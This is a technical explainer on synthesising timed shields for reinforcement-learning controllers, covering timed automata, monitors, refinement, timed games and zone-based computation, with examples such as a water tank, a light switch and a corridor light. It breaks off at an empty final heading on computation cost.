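# Timed shields for reinforcement learning: synthesis from timed automata, recovery guarantees and the cost in a platoon of cars

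## What a timed shield does and why a learning controller may need one

A timed shield is a small program that sits between an automatic controller and the machine it operates, and enforces a safety requirement that involves time. Engineers compute the shield in advance from the requirement. It intervenes only when the controller's next action, or its failure to act, would make a violation unavoidable. Learned controllers are good candidates for a shield because they tend to perform well on average but lack worst-case guarantees.

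Reinforcement learning produces a controller by trial and error. The learning program, called the agent, works in a loop with its surroundings, called the environment. At each step $t$ the agent receives the current state (for a car, perhaps its speed and the gap to the car ahead) and picks an action, such as braking or accelerating. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number, the reward. The rule by which the agent picks actions is its policy. Training adjusts the policy so as to make the expected value of the return as large as possible, where the return is

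$$R=\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,r_t .$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. During execution, which follows training, the policy controls the real system and is usually no longer updated.

### Why a penalty is not enough

Giving an agent a large negative reward for every violation makes it safer but doesn't rule out violations, because training maximises average reward and a rare disaster may barely lower the average. Suppose a risky action earns $g$ more reward than the safe one but leads to a crash with probability $p$, and the penalty for a crash is $P$. The risky action has the higher average reward whenever $g > pP$. Raising $P$ makes fewer risks worth taking, but for any finite $P$ the risk is still worth taking if a crash is improbable enough. The agent also has to incur the penalty to learn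 from it, so violations happen during training, and a danger that never came up in training may not affect the policy at all.

In *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems*, Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues (2023) trained an agent to keep a simulated ball bouncing for two minutes by hitting it now and then. Each hit carried a penalty of 1, and letting the ball die carried a penalty of 1,000. The trained policy needed about 48 hits per run, so the penalty for one dead ball was roughly twenty times the total for a successful run, yet the policy was still unsafe. They then tried penalties of 0, 10, 100 and 1,000 on five tasks, including an oil pump and a car following another car, and repeated the training ten times for each setting. Higher penalties made the agents safer but did not guarantee safety. Heavy penalties can also make a controller perform worse at its task, so the designer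 may end up with one that is neither safe nor efficient.

### What a shield does, and what time adds

A shield is a component that engineers compute from a safety requirement to keep a controller's actions within that requirement. "Safety" here means only that something bad never happens, and no later good behaviour can repair a violation. Unlike an alarm, a shield has to act before anything has gone wrong. A car heading for a cliff, for example, has to brake long before the edge. The computation therefore has to find every state from which the bad event can no longer be avoided, so that the shield can keep the system out of all of them.

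*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) uses the example of a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. An open valve lets in between 1 and 2 litres a second, and the outflow is between 0 and 1 litres a second. The tank must neither overflow nor run dry. To limit wear, the valve must also stay open or closed for at least three seconds after each change. The agent has to learn when to open and close the valve so that the heater uses little energy.

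Closing the valve one second after opening it breaks the three-second rule, but closing it two seconds later may be fine. Opening it with 95 litres in the tank breaks no rule immediately, but the valve must then stay open for three seconds, letting in up to 6 litres, and the tank overflows if nobody draws water. The shield therefore blocks opening above 93 litres. Closing the valve when the level is low risks emptying the tank, because up to 3 litres may drain before the valve can open again, so the shield keeps it open until the level reaches 4 litres. A controller can also break the rules by doing nothing, since a valve left open eventually floods the tank and a valve left shut eventually empties it. In that case the shield has to force a change at the last safe moment.

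In this example, time comes in ticks of one second. The controller sets the valve at every tick, so "leave it alone" is one of its actions, and the formal requirement expresses three seconds as three successive steps. This is good enough for a tank, but many controllers have no natural tick. An output may come at 2.71 seconds or at 2.72, and between outputs only time passes. With finer ticks of a millisecond, the requirement would have to express three seconds as 3,000 steps. A timed shield instead measures delays with real-valued clocks, in a model called a timed automaton (a finite state machine with clocks that it can test and reset). The shield can therefore permit waiting for a while and then forbid it.

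Timed shields extend the usual method. *Shield Synthesis for LTL Modulo Theories* (Rodríguez, Amir and colleagues, 2024) still described shielding as designed only for propositional logics, in which each basic statement is either true or false at each step. Clock values do not fit directly into such a logic.

### Before or after the controller, in training or in use

A pre-shield is a shield placed before the controller. It gives the controller a list of the actions that are currently safe, and the controller picks one. For a learning agent, this amounts to a new environment without the unsafe actions. A timed pre-shield can also list "wait", and when "wait" is no longer on the list, the controller must produce an output immediately. The controller has to accept such a list, which is easy to arrange in reinforcement learning but much harder with a finished product from another supplier.

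A post-shield checks each of the controller's outputs and replaces any that are unsafe. The controller can remain a black box, and its policy may have been trained long before, without a shield in mind. If the agent is still learning, though, it needs a rule for what reward to record for an action that the shield replaces, for example when the agent chose to accelerate and the shield braked instead. Alshiekh and colleagues consider two rules. The first records a punishment for the rejected action, which teaches the agent to avoid it without a violation ever taking place, but does not guarantee that the final policy is free of unsafe actions. The second gives the rejected action the reward that the replacement earned, so the agent has no reason to stop choosing it. Under either rule, the shield has to stay on after training. Alshiekh and colleagues also suggest letting the agent rank several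 actions. The shield then executes the highest-ranked safe one, and picks an action of its own only if all the ranked actions are unsafe.

Besides choosing the shield's position, engineers can choose whether it acts only during execution or during training as well. Having the shield on from the start makes obvious sense if the agent trains on a physical machine. It also lets the agent adapt to the shield during training. An agent trained without the shield may learn to choose actions that the shield keeps overriding after deployment.

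The literature uses "pre-shield" and "post-shield" for both distinctions, so the terms are easy to confuse. The June 2020 preprint that introduced timed shields names them by position. Its experiments with a platoon of cars use a post-shield throughout, in one condition only during execution and in another during training too. Brorholt and colleagues use "pre-shield" for a shield that is already active while the agent learns and "post-shield" for one that engineers add only after learning. Their scheme has no name for a post-shield, in the preprint's sense, that runs during training.

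Brorholt and colleagues found that pre-shielded agents outperformed post-shielded ones. In their comparison, the agent in training chooses from a list of safe actions while the deployed agent has its choices corrected, so both the shield's position and the phase in which it runs differ. The result is good evidence for training under a shield that offers only safe actions, but it does not settle which side of the controller a shield should go on. "Pre-shielding" and "post-shielding" are better defined by position, since a shield on either side can in principle run in either phase.

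### Where the idea came from

Shields are a form of runtime enforcement. The survey *On the Runtime Enforcement of Timed Properties* distinguishes monitors, which observe a running system, from enforcers, which change what it does. Early enforcers halted a program at the first violation, suppressed or inserted actions, or delayed actions until they were known to be safe. None of these methods works for a digital circuit that must output a value at every step.

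In 2015 Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues proposed the first shields for such circuits in *Shield Synthesis*. They were concerned with hardware verification rather than learning. A hardware design may be too complex to verify, but its few critical properties can still be enforced from outside. One of their examples is a traffic light where a highway crosses a farm road. The two roads must never have green together, both must have red when an emergency vehicle approaches, and both must be red for a moment before green switches from one road to the other. If the controller outputs two greens, the shield changes the output to a legal one.

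After a violation, the shield cannot observe which legal output the controller's internal state corresponds to, so it tracks every possibility and discards those that later outputs contradict. Bloem and colleagues limited the resulting interference to at most $k$ consecutive steps. If a second violation occurs during those steps, the shield enters a fail-safe mode that still enforces the properties but no longer tries to keep its outputs close to the controller's.

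A separate line of work had by then combined learning with real time. In 2014 David, Jensen and colleagues, in *On Time with Minimal Expected Cost!*, asked how to minimise average cost while guaranteeing a deadline. In their introductory example a job begins with a stage that lasts anywhere from 0 to 100 time units, with every duration equally likely. The controller then chooses how to finish:

| Choice | Further time needed | Cost per time unit | Expected cost if chosen at once | Latest start for a deadline of 210 |
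| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Route b | 20 to 140 | 2 | 160 | 70 |
| Route a | 60 to 120 | 3 | 270 | 90 |
| Stay put | 90 to 100 | 4 | 380 | always in time |

With no deadline, the best policy is to take route b immediately, at an expected cost of 160. With a deadline of 210, route b is legal only up to time 70, because it may need 140 units, and route a only up to time 90. After time 90, only staying put is legal. Taking the cheapest legal choice at each moment gives an expected cost of $0.7\cdot160+0.2\cdot270+0.1\cdot380=204$. This is 44 more than without the deadline, but far less than the cost of 380 for always staying put, which is also safe.

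Uppaal-Tiga, a tool that solves games on timed automata, computes every choice that still allows the deadline to be met. David and colleagues call this set the most permissive strategy. Reinforcement learning starts from random choices within the set and improves on them. The strategy therefore acts as a timed pre-shield, although David and colleagues do not use that term.

Alshiekh and colleagues brought shields into reinforcement learning in a 2018 AAAI paper, which still counted time in steps. The 2020 preprint, by members of the Graz group behind the first shields and the Aalborg group behind the timed strategies, combined the two lines of work by computing shields from timed automata and attaching them to a learning agent. Its proofs for the recovery and pre-shield constructions are a few lines each.

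### The four promises

The 2020 preprint defines four properties that a timed shield can have. In plain words:

- Correctness: the controller and the shield together never violate the requirement, whatever the controller does.
- No unnecessary deviation: as long as the controller makes no mistake, a post-shield passes its outputs on unchanged. The counterpart for a pre-shield is that every safe action is on the list.
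- Guaranteed recovery: after a mistake by the controller, the shield at some point goes back to passing on every output unchanged.
- Recovery within a bound: the same, and within a time $T$ fixed in advance.

A shield's correctness depends on the assumptions about the environment in its requirement and model. For example, the 93-litre limit on the water tank is right only if the inflow never exceeds 2 litres a second. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) criticises existing shielding techniques because they typically assume that the safety-relevant behaviour of the environment is known, which is seldom true in practice.

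The two recovery guarantees also require the controller to make only one mistake, of a kind the designers listed beforehand, and otherwise behave correctly. Even then, a shield with guaranteed recovery may not exist. If the mistake alters a clock that the controller never resets, the shield's and the controller's values for that clock can never match again.

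## Writing the timing requirement as a timed automaton

All four guarantees refer to a requirement, which is also the only input to the program that computes a shield. The requirement must therefore be written in a form that has exactly one meaning. *It's Time to Play Safe* by Bloem, Jensen and colleagues (2020), the preprint that introduced timed shields, uses a timed input/output automaton. Engineers draw such an automaton as circles joined by arrows.

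Formally, a timed input/output automaton is a tuple

$$\mathcal{A}=(L,\ell_0,\Sigma^?,\Sigma^!,X,E,I).$$

- $L$ is a finite set of locations (the circles), and the automaton starts in $\ell_0$.
- $\Sigma^?$ is the set of inputs, which the automaton receives, and $\Sigma^!$ is the set of outputs, which it produces. Diagrams mark inputs with a question mark and outputs with an exclamation mark.
- $X$ is a finite set of clocks. They hold real numbers, start at 0 and all advance at the same rate.
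- $E$ is the set of edges (the arrows). An edge $(\ell,\psi,\alpha,Y,\ell')$ leads from $\ell$ to $\ell'$ with the action $\alpha$. Its guard $\psi$ is a condition that the clocks must meet at that moment, and $Y$ lists the clocks that the edge resets to 0.
- $I$ gives each location an invariant, a condition that the clocks must meet for as long as the automaton stays there.

Guards and invariants compare clocks with whole numbers, as in $x\ge 1$ or $x\le 5$, and can join several comparisons with "and". A guard allows an action at certain times but doesn't force it to happen. An invariant can force the automaton to act by a deadline. Under $x\le 5$, the automaton has to leave the location, or reset $x$, by the time $x$ reaches 5. In the usual definition, for example in *Dynamic Observers for Fault Diagnosis of Timed Systems* (2010), invariants contain only upper bounds.

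A state of the automaton is a pair $(\ell,\nu)$, where $\nu$ gives the value of every clock. The location alone is not enough, because a light that came on 0.3 time units ago and one that came on 4.8 time units ago may have different legal futures. So a diagram with two circles can have infinitely many states. (Tools cope with this by grouping clock values into zones.) From a state, two kinds of step are possible:

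$$(\ell,\nu)\xrightarrow{\;\delta\;}(\ell,\nu+\delta)\quad\text{if }\nu+\delta\text{ satisfies }I(\ell),$$

$$(\ell,\nu)\xrightarrow{\;\alpha\;}(\ell',\nu[Y])\quad\text{if }\nu\text{ satisfies }\psi\text{ and }\nu[Y]\text{ satisfies }I(\ell').$$

The top line describes a delay, which adds $\delta$ to every clock and leaves the location unchanged. The bottom line describes an action, which takes no time. Here $\nu[Y]$ means $\nu$ with the clocks in $Y$ set to 0. A timed trace is a sequence of alternating delays and actions.

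### The light switch

The running example of Bloem and colleagues is a light switch. Once the light is on, it must keep that setting for 1 to 5 time units. While it is off, the switch must blink at least once every 3 time units. If the only outputs are *on* and *off*, blinking amounts to coming on again within 3 time units. With all bounds inclusive, two locations and one clock $x$ are enough:

| Location | Invariant | Outgoing edge | Guard | Clocks reset |
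| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Off (start) | $x\le 3$ | *on!*, to On | none | $x$ |
| On | $x\le 5$ | *off!*, to Off | $x\ge 1$ | $x$ |

Both edges reset $x$, so the same clock measures the time since the light came on and, later, the time since it went off. Here is an allowed trace, with each state given as a location and the value of $x$:

$$(\text{Off},0)\xrightarrow{2}(\text{Off},2)\xrightarrow{on!}(\text{On},0)\xrightarrow{4}(\text{On},4)\xrightarrow{off!}(\text{Off},0)\xrightarrow{3}(\text{Off},3)\xrightarrow{on!}(\text{On},0)$$

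The light comes on at time 2, goes off at time 6 and comes on again at time 9, at the last legal moment.

Suppose the light comes on at time 2 and goes off at time 2.5. When it goes off, $x=0.5$, so the guard $x\ge 1$ fails and the automaton has no enabled edge for the output. The output violates the requirement because it comes too early.

Suppose instead that the light comes on at time 2 and goes off at time 7.2. The invariant $x\le 5$ permits no delay beyond time 7, so the requirement is broken as soon as time 7 passes, whether or not the light goes off later. A shield can prevent the early violation by blocking the output, but to prevent this one it has to switch the light off itself by time 7.

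### Determinism and readiness for every input

The synthesis of a shield works only if the automaton meets two further conditions.

The specification must be deterministic, meaning that a given action from a given state always leads to the same next state. *Timed I/O Automata* (Goorden, Larsen and colleagues, 2023) sets out the theory behind such specifications and gives the standard check. If two edges with the same action leave the same location and their guards can hold at the same time, both edges must have the same target and the same resets.

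Suppose instead that the light switch had a second *off!* edge, leading to a location Standby where the light may stay dark for 60 time units. After an *off*, an outside observer could not tell whether the next *on* was due within 3 time units or within 60. A trace is legal if at least one path through the automaton permits it, so 10 time units of darkness would be legal, but an observer that followed the edge to Off would report a violation.

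With clocks involved, an observer can't in general handle nondeterminism by following every route at once. *Time for Timed Monitorability* (Grosen, Kauffman and colleagues, 2025) proves that no algorithm can take an arbitrary nondeterministic timed automaton and an observed trace and always work out whether the trace already determines if the requirement is met. Such an algorithm exists for deterministic timed automata, but they can express fewer requirements. Where either kind of automaton would do, determinism also saves effort. *A Verified Approach for Checking Real-Time Specification Patterns* (2013) reports that a deterministic observer for a deadline is more efficient than a nondeterministic one, judged by the size of the state graphs and the verification time.

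The automaton must also be input-enabled, meaning that it can receive any input in any state. When several automata run together and one produces an output, all the others receive it at the same instant. If one of them has no edge for that output, the joint step does not exist in the model. For example, if an observer has no edge for *off* at $x=0.5$, the light in the model cannot go off at that moment. The analysis then finds no violation, even though the real light can still go off.

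Goorden and colleagues give a more general reason, which is that nobody can prevent an input from arriving, even if the system then behaves unpredictably. In one of their examples, a researcher turns coffee or tea into publications within set times. If tea arrives too late, the automaton moves to an explicit error location, and nothing is guaranteed about what happens next.

Drawing an edge for every input clutters a diagram, so people often leave some out. Goorden and colleagues point out two reasonable ways to read a missing edge. The automaton may ignore the input and stay where it is, or the input may lead to an error location. The choice matters for an observer, because one that ignores every output it has no edge for will never find a violation.

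### Refinement and the monitor

The specification of the light switch leaves a lot open. One product may keep the light on for 2 time units and another for 4.9, and both are fine. The relation between a system and a specification that it satisfies is called refinement. A system refines a specification, written $\text{Sys}\le\text{Spec}$, if there is a relation $R$ between their states that contains the pair of starting states and meets three conditions for every pair $(p,q)$ in $R$, with $p$ a state of the system and $q$ a state of the specification:

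1. Every input that $q$ can receive, $p$ can receive too.
2. Every output that $p$ can produce, $q$ can produce too.
3. Every delay that $p$ can make, $q$ can make too.

In each case the two resulting states must again form a pair in $R$. A switch that keeps the light on for 2 to 4 time units and off for at most 1 refines the specification. A switch that keeps it on for 2 to 6 does not, because it can still delay at $x=5$ when the specification cannot. A switch that does nothing also fails, because it can keep delaying after the specification no longer can.

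Checking refinement directly means comparing two automata with infinitely many states. A monitor makes this easier. It is a copy of the specification that only observes, and it enters an error location, ERR, at the first violation. For the light switch, the construction goes as follows:

1. Copy the locations, clocks and edges, and turn every output into an input.
2. Add an edge to ERR wherever the specification has no edge for an output. An *on* in location On leads to ERR, and so does an *off* in location Off, or an *off* in On while $x<1$.
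3. Remove the invariants and add edges to ERR that become available when time runs out, at $x>3$ in Off and at $x>5$ in On. These edges need no output.

The edges for running out of time are easy to forget. Bloem and colleagues describe the error as the observation of an output that the specification does not allow. Taken literally, this would miss a system that never produces an output. Keeping the invariants in the monitor would miss it too. Automata that run together can only delay if every one of them can delay, so an invariant $x\le 5$ in the monitor would stop time for the whole model at $x=5$, and the analysis would never get past the deadline to find the violation.

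With the monitor in place, Bloem and colleagues can state the theorem that the rest of the construction depends on. For a deterministic specification and every system,

$$\text{Sys}\le\text{Spec}\iff(\text{Sys}\mid\text{mSpec})\models A\Box\,\neg\,\text{mSpec.ERR}.$$

Here mSpec is the monitor, the vertical bar means that the two run together, and $A\Box$ means "on every possible run, at every moment". So a system meets the specification exactly when the monitor cannot reach its error location.

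The preprint gives no proof, but the argument is short. Suppose the monitor can reach ERR. Then some run ends with an output or a delay that the specification could not match. Since the specification is deterministic, it could only have been in one state at that point, so no choice of $R$ can avoid the mismatch, and the system does not refine the specification. Now suppose the monitor cannot reach ERR. Let $R$ contain every pair of states that the system and the monitor can reach together. The conditions on outputs and delays hold because any violation would lead to ERR, and the condition on inputs holds because both automata accept every input. The system therefore refines the specification.

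Comparing two automata now reduces to checking whether one location is reachable, which existing tools can do. The shield then has to keep the monitor out of ERR, whatever the controller does.

A monitor that runs alongside a real system also has to detect when the passage of time alone has determined whether a requirement is met or violated. Grosen and colleagues consider a requirement that an event $b$ must occur between times 20 and 40. After some other event at time 5.1, at least 14.9 time units must pass before the requirement can be met, and at least 34.9 before it can be violated, so the monitor doesn't need to check for either outcome sooner. In the light-switch example, a monitor that observes *on* at time 2 can set a timer for time 7 and otherwise react only to outputs.

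### From a sentence to an automaton

Most requirements start out as a sentence, which may leave open several decisions needed to write the automaton. Grosen and colleagues mention the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine whose faults killed patients in the 1980s. Its control program had to wait eight seconds before switching between X-rays and electrons.

The first step is to choose the events. Changes of mode are outputs, such as *xray!* and *electron!*. If the operator's command also matters, it is an input, *select?*. Anything that is not an event in the automaton cannot break the requirement or reset a clock.

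The designer next decides what each clock measures by choosing which event resets it to zero. The eight seconds could run from the last change of mode or from the operator's command. If they run from the last change, two locations are enough, with the guard $x\ge 8$ and a reset of $x$ on both edges. Neither location needs an invariant, because the machine may stay in one mode indefinitely. If they run from the command, *select?* resets $x$ and leads to a waiting location, and the edge out of it has the guard $x\ge 8$. The designer must then decide whether a second command, arriving after 6 seconds, also resets the clock. If it does, the change can happen at the earliest 14 seconds after the first command, and otherwise after 8.

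An extra clock reset makes a minimum wait stricter, but it weakens a deadline and may remove the deadline altogether. If a grant must follow every request within 5 time units and every request resets the clock, then requests at times 0, 4, 8 and so on keep the clock below 5, and no grant is ever due. The correct automaton resets the clock only at the first request after a grant, and one grant answers all outstanding requests. If each request needs its own grant, each outstanding request needs its own clock. An automaton has a fixed number of clocks, so this version works only if the number of outstanding requests is limited.

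Leaving out a reset can be just as bad. If *off!* in the light switch does not reset $x$, the automaton enters Off with whatever value $x$ had in On. The invariant of Off is $x\le 3$, so an *off* at $x=4$ is no longer possible. A light still on at $x=3.5$ is then stuck, because it can't go off and can't stay on past $x=5$.

Leaving out an invariant is probably the easiest mistake to make. If the only rule for location On is the guard $1\le x\le 5$ on the *off!* edge, the automaton forbids switching the light off late, at $x=6$, but permits leaving it on for ever, because without an invariant nothing limits the time spent in On.

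The time bounds in a timed automaton must be whole numbers, so the designer picks a unit of time that makes them whole, such as milliseconds for a limit of 0.745 s. Each bound is also either closed ($x\le 5$) or open ($x<5$), and "within 5 time units" can mean either. In *A Verified Approach for Checking Real-Time Specification Patterns*, for example, the observer can report an error when the awaited event comes exactly at the deadline.

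Closed bounds are better for deadlines that a shield has to enforce. The post-shield of Bloem and colleagues waits until the last legal moment to switch off before it acts unprompted. That moment exists with $x\le 5$ but not with $x<5$, where any legal moment is followed by a later legal one. Goorden and colleagues' quick test for contradictions also rules out open upper bounds, because it requires an invariant to hold at the upper limit of the clock values it allows.

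However, Jensen, Larsen and Srba show in *Real-Time Strategy Synthesis for Timed-Arc Petri Net Games via Discretization* that, even with closed guards, a safe strategy can exist in discrete time when none exists in continuous time.

Before computing a shield, it's worth checking that some system can meet the requirement. Goorden and colleagues specify a coffee machine with the invariant $x\le 4$ in the location where coffee is due and the guard $x\ge 5$ on the coffee edge. The clock can't pass 4, and the machine can't output anything by then, so no machine satisfies the specification. In another version, the contradiction arises only after the machine serves tea, so a machine that never serves tea can still satisfy the specification.

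A system can also meet every deadline by taking infinitely many actions in zero time. Without the one-unit minimum in location On, a light that switched on and off endlessly at time 0 would satisfy the specification, because no clock would ever reach a deadline. Goorden and colleagues leave this problem to future work, but the minimum prevents it in the light switch because every full cycle takes at least one time unit.

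### Requirements that do not fit

Some requirements set no deadline that an invariant could express. *On the monitorability of linear-time timed logics* (Amara, Foughali and colleagues, 2026) contrasts requiring a grant eventually after every request with requiring one within 5 time units. If the grant only has to come eventually, no finite wait proves a violation, because the grant may still come, so a shield for this requirement would never be triggered. With the 5-unit deadline, a violation can be detected as soon as the time runs out without a grant.

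In 2025, Amara and colleagues published the first study of which timed requirements are worth monitoring, and Grosen and colleagues later published the second. Grosen and colleagues call a requirement strongly monitorable if, whatever has happened so far, some continuation would settle whether the requirement holds. An algorithm can decide this for deterministic timed automata, but none can for nondeterministic ones. Strong monitorability is too weak for a shield, though. For example, "the event $a$ happens at some point" is strongly monitorable because one $a$ shows that it holds, but no finite observation can show that it has been violated.

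A shield needs a requirement for which a monitor can detect every violation after a finite time and never raises a false alarm. Amara and colleagues call this violation monitorability and give a test for it in MTL, a widely used logic for timed requirements. A formula passes if every "until" without a time limit stands under an odd number of negations. The test permits "never", which is a negated "eventually", but not a plain "eventually".

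Other requirements can't be written as timed automata because of how clocks work. A clock measures the time since its last reset and cannot pause, so it can't add up how long a light has been on over a day of switching. It also can't represent a distance or a speed, because every clock grows by exactly 1 per time unit. The gap between two cars grows or shrinks at a rate that depends on both cars' speeds, so "stay more than 5 metres apart" doesn't fit into a timed automaton, although "brake within 2 seconds of the warning" does.

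The platoon shield in *Experiments for "It's Time to Play Safe"* (2020), the code published with the preprint, has the condition `distance > 5`, so its model has to track distance as well as clocks.

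## Computing which actions are still safe

A shield must do more than check each action against the requirement, because an action that meets the requirement now can make a later violation unavoidable. Opening the water tank's valve at 95 litres is one example.

Take a corridor light with a call button. After a call, the light must come on, stay on for at least 4 time units, and be off again within 6 units of the call. Further calls have no effect until the light is off again. Clock $y$ measures the time since the call and clock $x$ the time since the light came on. The monitor has three locations besides ERR, and it also enters ERR on any output that the table does not list:

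| Location | Legal event | Clock reset | Leads to ERR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Idle (start, light off) | *call?*, to Called | $y$ | any output |
| Called (light off) | *on!*, to Lit | $x$ | $y>6$ |
| Lit | *off!* if $x\ge 4$, to Idle | none | *off!* while $x<4$, or $y>6$ |

Suppose the light comes on 3 units after the call, which no rule forbids. The light may not go off before $y=7$, but the deadline is $y=6$, so a violation is already certain 3 units before it happens. A shield that checked one action at a time would allow the *on*, then block an *off* at $y=5$ for coming too early, and at $y=6$ no legal action would remain.

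### The timed game

Engineers find the doomed states by treating the problem as a timed game, which is a timed automaton in which each action belongs to either the shield or an opponent. In the corridor, the shield controls *on* and *off*, and the opponent controls when somebody presses the button. With a post-shield, the opponent also includes the controller, whose outputs the shield can replace but not prevent.

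A strategy tells the shield what it may do in each state. Bloem and colleagues define it as a function $\omega$ that assigns a set of options to a location $\ell$ and clock values $\nu$:

$$\omega(\ell,\nu)\subseteq\Sigma_C\cup\{\lambda\}.$$

$\Sigma_C$ contains the shield's actions, and $\lambda$ means "wait". Time can pass only while $\lambda$ is among the options. The strategy depends only on the current state, which is sufficient for safety games.

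A strategy is winning if it keeps the game out of ERR whatever the opponent does. The winning region is the set of states from which the shield has a winning strategy. A last-chance state is a state in the winning region from which any further delay would take the game outside the region, so the shield must make sure an output happens immediately.

Players in a timed game don't take turns as chess players do. *On the Synthesis of Discrete Controllers for Timed Systems* (1995), by Maler, Pnueli and Sifakis, illustrates this with a pursuit. A runner needs $e_1$ seconds to reach a junction, then $e_2$ seconds to reach either of two bridges and $e_3$ seconds to cross it. Her opponent chooses when to block one of the bridges, but must do so within $d$ seconds of the start. The runner wins if she arrives in less than $c$ seconds.

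If she sets off for a bridge while he is still undecided, he blocks that one. Her winning strategy is to stand at the junction until he has had to choose, and it works exactly when

$$\max(d,e_1)+e_2+e_3<c.$$

With $d=5$, $e_1=3$, $e_2=2$ and $e_3=1$, she can guarantee arrival after 8 seconds but no sooner. Waiting is itself a move here, and it carries a risk because the opponent can act at any moment during the wait.

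### Why the opponent is hostile

Synthesis treats the environment as hostile, even though a person who presses a light button isn't trying to defeat the shield. In *An Introduction to Automatic Synthesis of Discrete and Timed Controllers*, Cassez, Larsen and colleagues explain this assumption with a juggler who has to keep two plates spinning on sticks. A mosquito sometimes touches a plate, which shortens the time that the plate stays up by one unit, and then keeps away from both plates for at least $D$ units. The mosquito flies at random, but the juggler needs a method that works for every flight path, including the worst one. Treating the mosquito as an enemy expresses this requirement as a game.

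The same reasoning covers a learned controller, whose behaviour may be hard to predict or may change with more training. The resulting shield is cautious because it also guards against behaviour that the real controller would never show. Bloem and colleagues treat the controller as an adversary throughout and leave the cases between an adversarial and a cooperative controller to future work.

The opponent is hostile but can make only the moves that the model allows. For example, the mosquito cannot return before $D$ time units have passed, and the button in the corridor cannot switch off the light.

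### Working backwards from the error

The winning region follows from a calculation that starts at ERR and collects losing states. Each round adds the states from which the shield cannot avoid the losing states found so far. For the corridor light, three rounds are enough:

1. In Lit, the shield can escape ERR only by switching off at a moment when $x\ge4$ and $y\le6$. From clock values $(x,y)$ it therefore needs a delay $d\ge0$ with $x+d\ge4$ and $y+d\le6$. Such a delay exists exactly when $y\le6$ and $y-x\le2$, so all other states in Lit are losing. In Called, the states with $y>6$ are losing because the deadline has passed. The other states in Called survive this round, since the light can still come on legally.
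2. Switching on in Called leads to Lit with $x=0$ and $y$ unchanged. Round 1 marked that state as losing if $y>2$. Waiting only makes $y$ larger, so every state in Called with $y>2$ is losing too.
3. A call in Idle leads to Called with $y=0$, which is not losing. This round adds nothing, and the calculation stops.

The states that remain form the winning region. In each of them, the safe choices are those that do not leave the region:

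| Location | Winning region | Safe choices |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Idle | all clock values | wait |
| Called | $y\le2$ | wait or *on* while $y<2$; only *on* at $y=2$ |
| Lit | $y\le6$ and $y-x\le2$ | wait while $x<4$; wait or *off* from $x=4$ while $y<6$; only *off* at $y=6$ |

The last-chance states are those in Called with $y=2$ and those in Lit with $y=6$. If the light comes on when $y=2$, then $x$ reaches 4 exactly when $y$ reaches 6, so the light can legally be switched off only at that instant.

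*Controller Synthesis for Timed Automata* (Asarin, Maler and colleagues, 1998) gives this calculation in a general form. It starts from the allowed states, removes the bad ones, and treats acting and waiting separately. An action is safe if it leads to a state still in the set, whatever the opponent does at the same moment. Waiting is safe if the shield can wait either forever or until it has a safe action, and the opponent cannot force it out of the set in the meantime. A state is losing if the shield can only put off failure for a limited time. The light that came on at $y=3$ is in such a state, with 3 units left.

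Every cycle of the automaton must reset some clock and later require that clock to have reached at least 1, which rules out infinitely many actions in zero time. The corridor light meets this condition because of its 4-unit minimum.

### All the safe choices, not one plan

"Switch on at once, and off 4 units later" is a winning plan for the corridor, but it would be useless as a shield because it would leave the controller nothing to decide. The controller may have reasons to wait that the requirement doesn't cover, such as saving energy or someone still being in the corridor.

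Asarin and colleagues prove that their algorithm finds the largest sets of safe states and safe moves, including waiting. The resulting strategy contains every other strategy that keeps the game within the allowed states. This largest strategy exists because safety can be checked one move at a time. If two moves both keep the game in the winning region, the shield can permit both.

This fails for a goal without a deadline, because the goal is still reachable after any single wait, so the system could be allowed to wait forever and never reach it. With a deadline, the strategy stops allowing "wait" in the last state from which acting immediately can still reach the goal in time.

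### Zones

A program cannot examine infinitely many states one by one. The corridor calculation instead worked with sets of states, each described by one or two inequalities. Such a set is called a zone, and it contains all the clock values that satisfy given bounds on the clocks and on the differences between them.

The steps of the backward calculation are operations on zones. The starting point is the zone in which *off* is legal:

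$$\{x\ge4,\ y\le6\}.$$

Undoing a delay gives all the clock values from which time alone leads into this zone. Both clocks grow at the same rate, so their difference stays fixed during a delay, and the result needs a bound on it:

$$\{y\le6,\ y-x\le2\}.$$

Undoing the reset that *on* performs means setting $x=0$ in these inequalities, which leaves

$$\{y\le2\}.$$

A computer can carry out all of these operations on the inequalities, without ever listing a clock value.

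Asarin and colleagues show that none of the operations requires a constant larger than $k$, the largest number in the automaton. With a fixed number of clocks and constants up to $k$, such inequalities can define only finitely many sets. Each round either removes something or changes nothing, so the calculation always terminates, and an algorithm can always decide whether a shield exists.

This argument depends on the quantities being clocks. Asarin and colleagues note that the same method applies in principle to quantities that change in more complicated ways, but is then no longer guaranteed to finish.

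### How Uppaal-Tiga solves a game

A purely backward calculation can waste computation on states that never occur. In the corridor, the call always comes before the light, so $x$ can never exceed $y$ in Lit. The calculation above nevertheless classified the state with $x=5$ and $y=1$ as winning.

Searching forward from the start avoids such states, but it groups states into nodes, each consisting of a location and a zone. The node for Called contains every value of $y$ from 0 upwards, so it mixes winning and losing states, and marking the whole node as won or lost gives wrong answers. An earlier remedy split the nodes finely enough in advance, but this required a very large amount of computation.

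*Efficient On-the-fly Algorithms for the Analysis of Timed Games* (Cassez, David and colleagues, 2005) combines forward and backward search. Uppaal-Tiga, the tool that Bloem and colleagues use for their shields, implements algorithms of this kind. The search runs forward, building nodes as it reaches them, and records which part of each node's zone is already known to be winning. When that part grows, the algorithm goes back to the nodes that lead there and recalculates their winning parts. It can stop as soon as it has determined whether the starting state is winning, often long before it has reached every node.

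The algorithm is written for a player who wants to reach a goal. If $X$ is the set of states already known to be winning for that player, the recalculation uses the operator

$$\pi(X)=\text{Pred}_t\bigl(X\cup\text{cPred}(X),\ \text{uPred}(\overline{X})\bigr).$$

Here $\text{cPred}(X)$ contains the states where the player has an action leading into $X$, and $\text{uPred}(\overline{X})$ contains the states where the opponent has an action leading out of $X$. $\text{Pred}_t(A,B)$ contains the states that can reach $A$ by letting time pass, while avoiding $B$. In a safety game, the opponent's goal is to reach ERR. The method therefore swaps the players, computes the states from which the opponent can force a violation, and takes all other states as the shield's winning region.

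### What the computation costs

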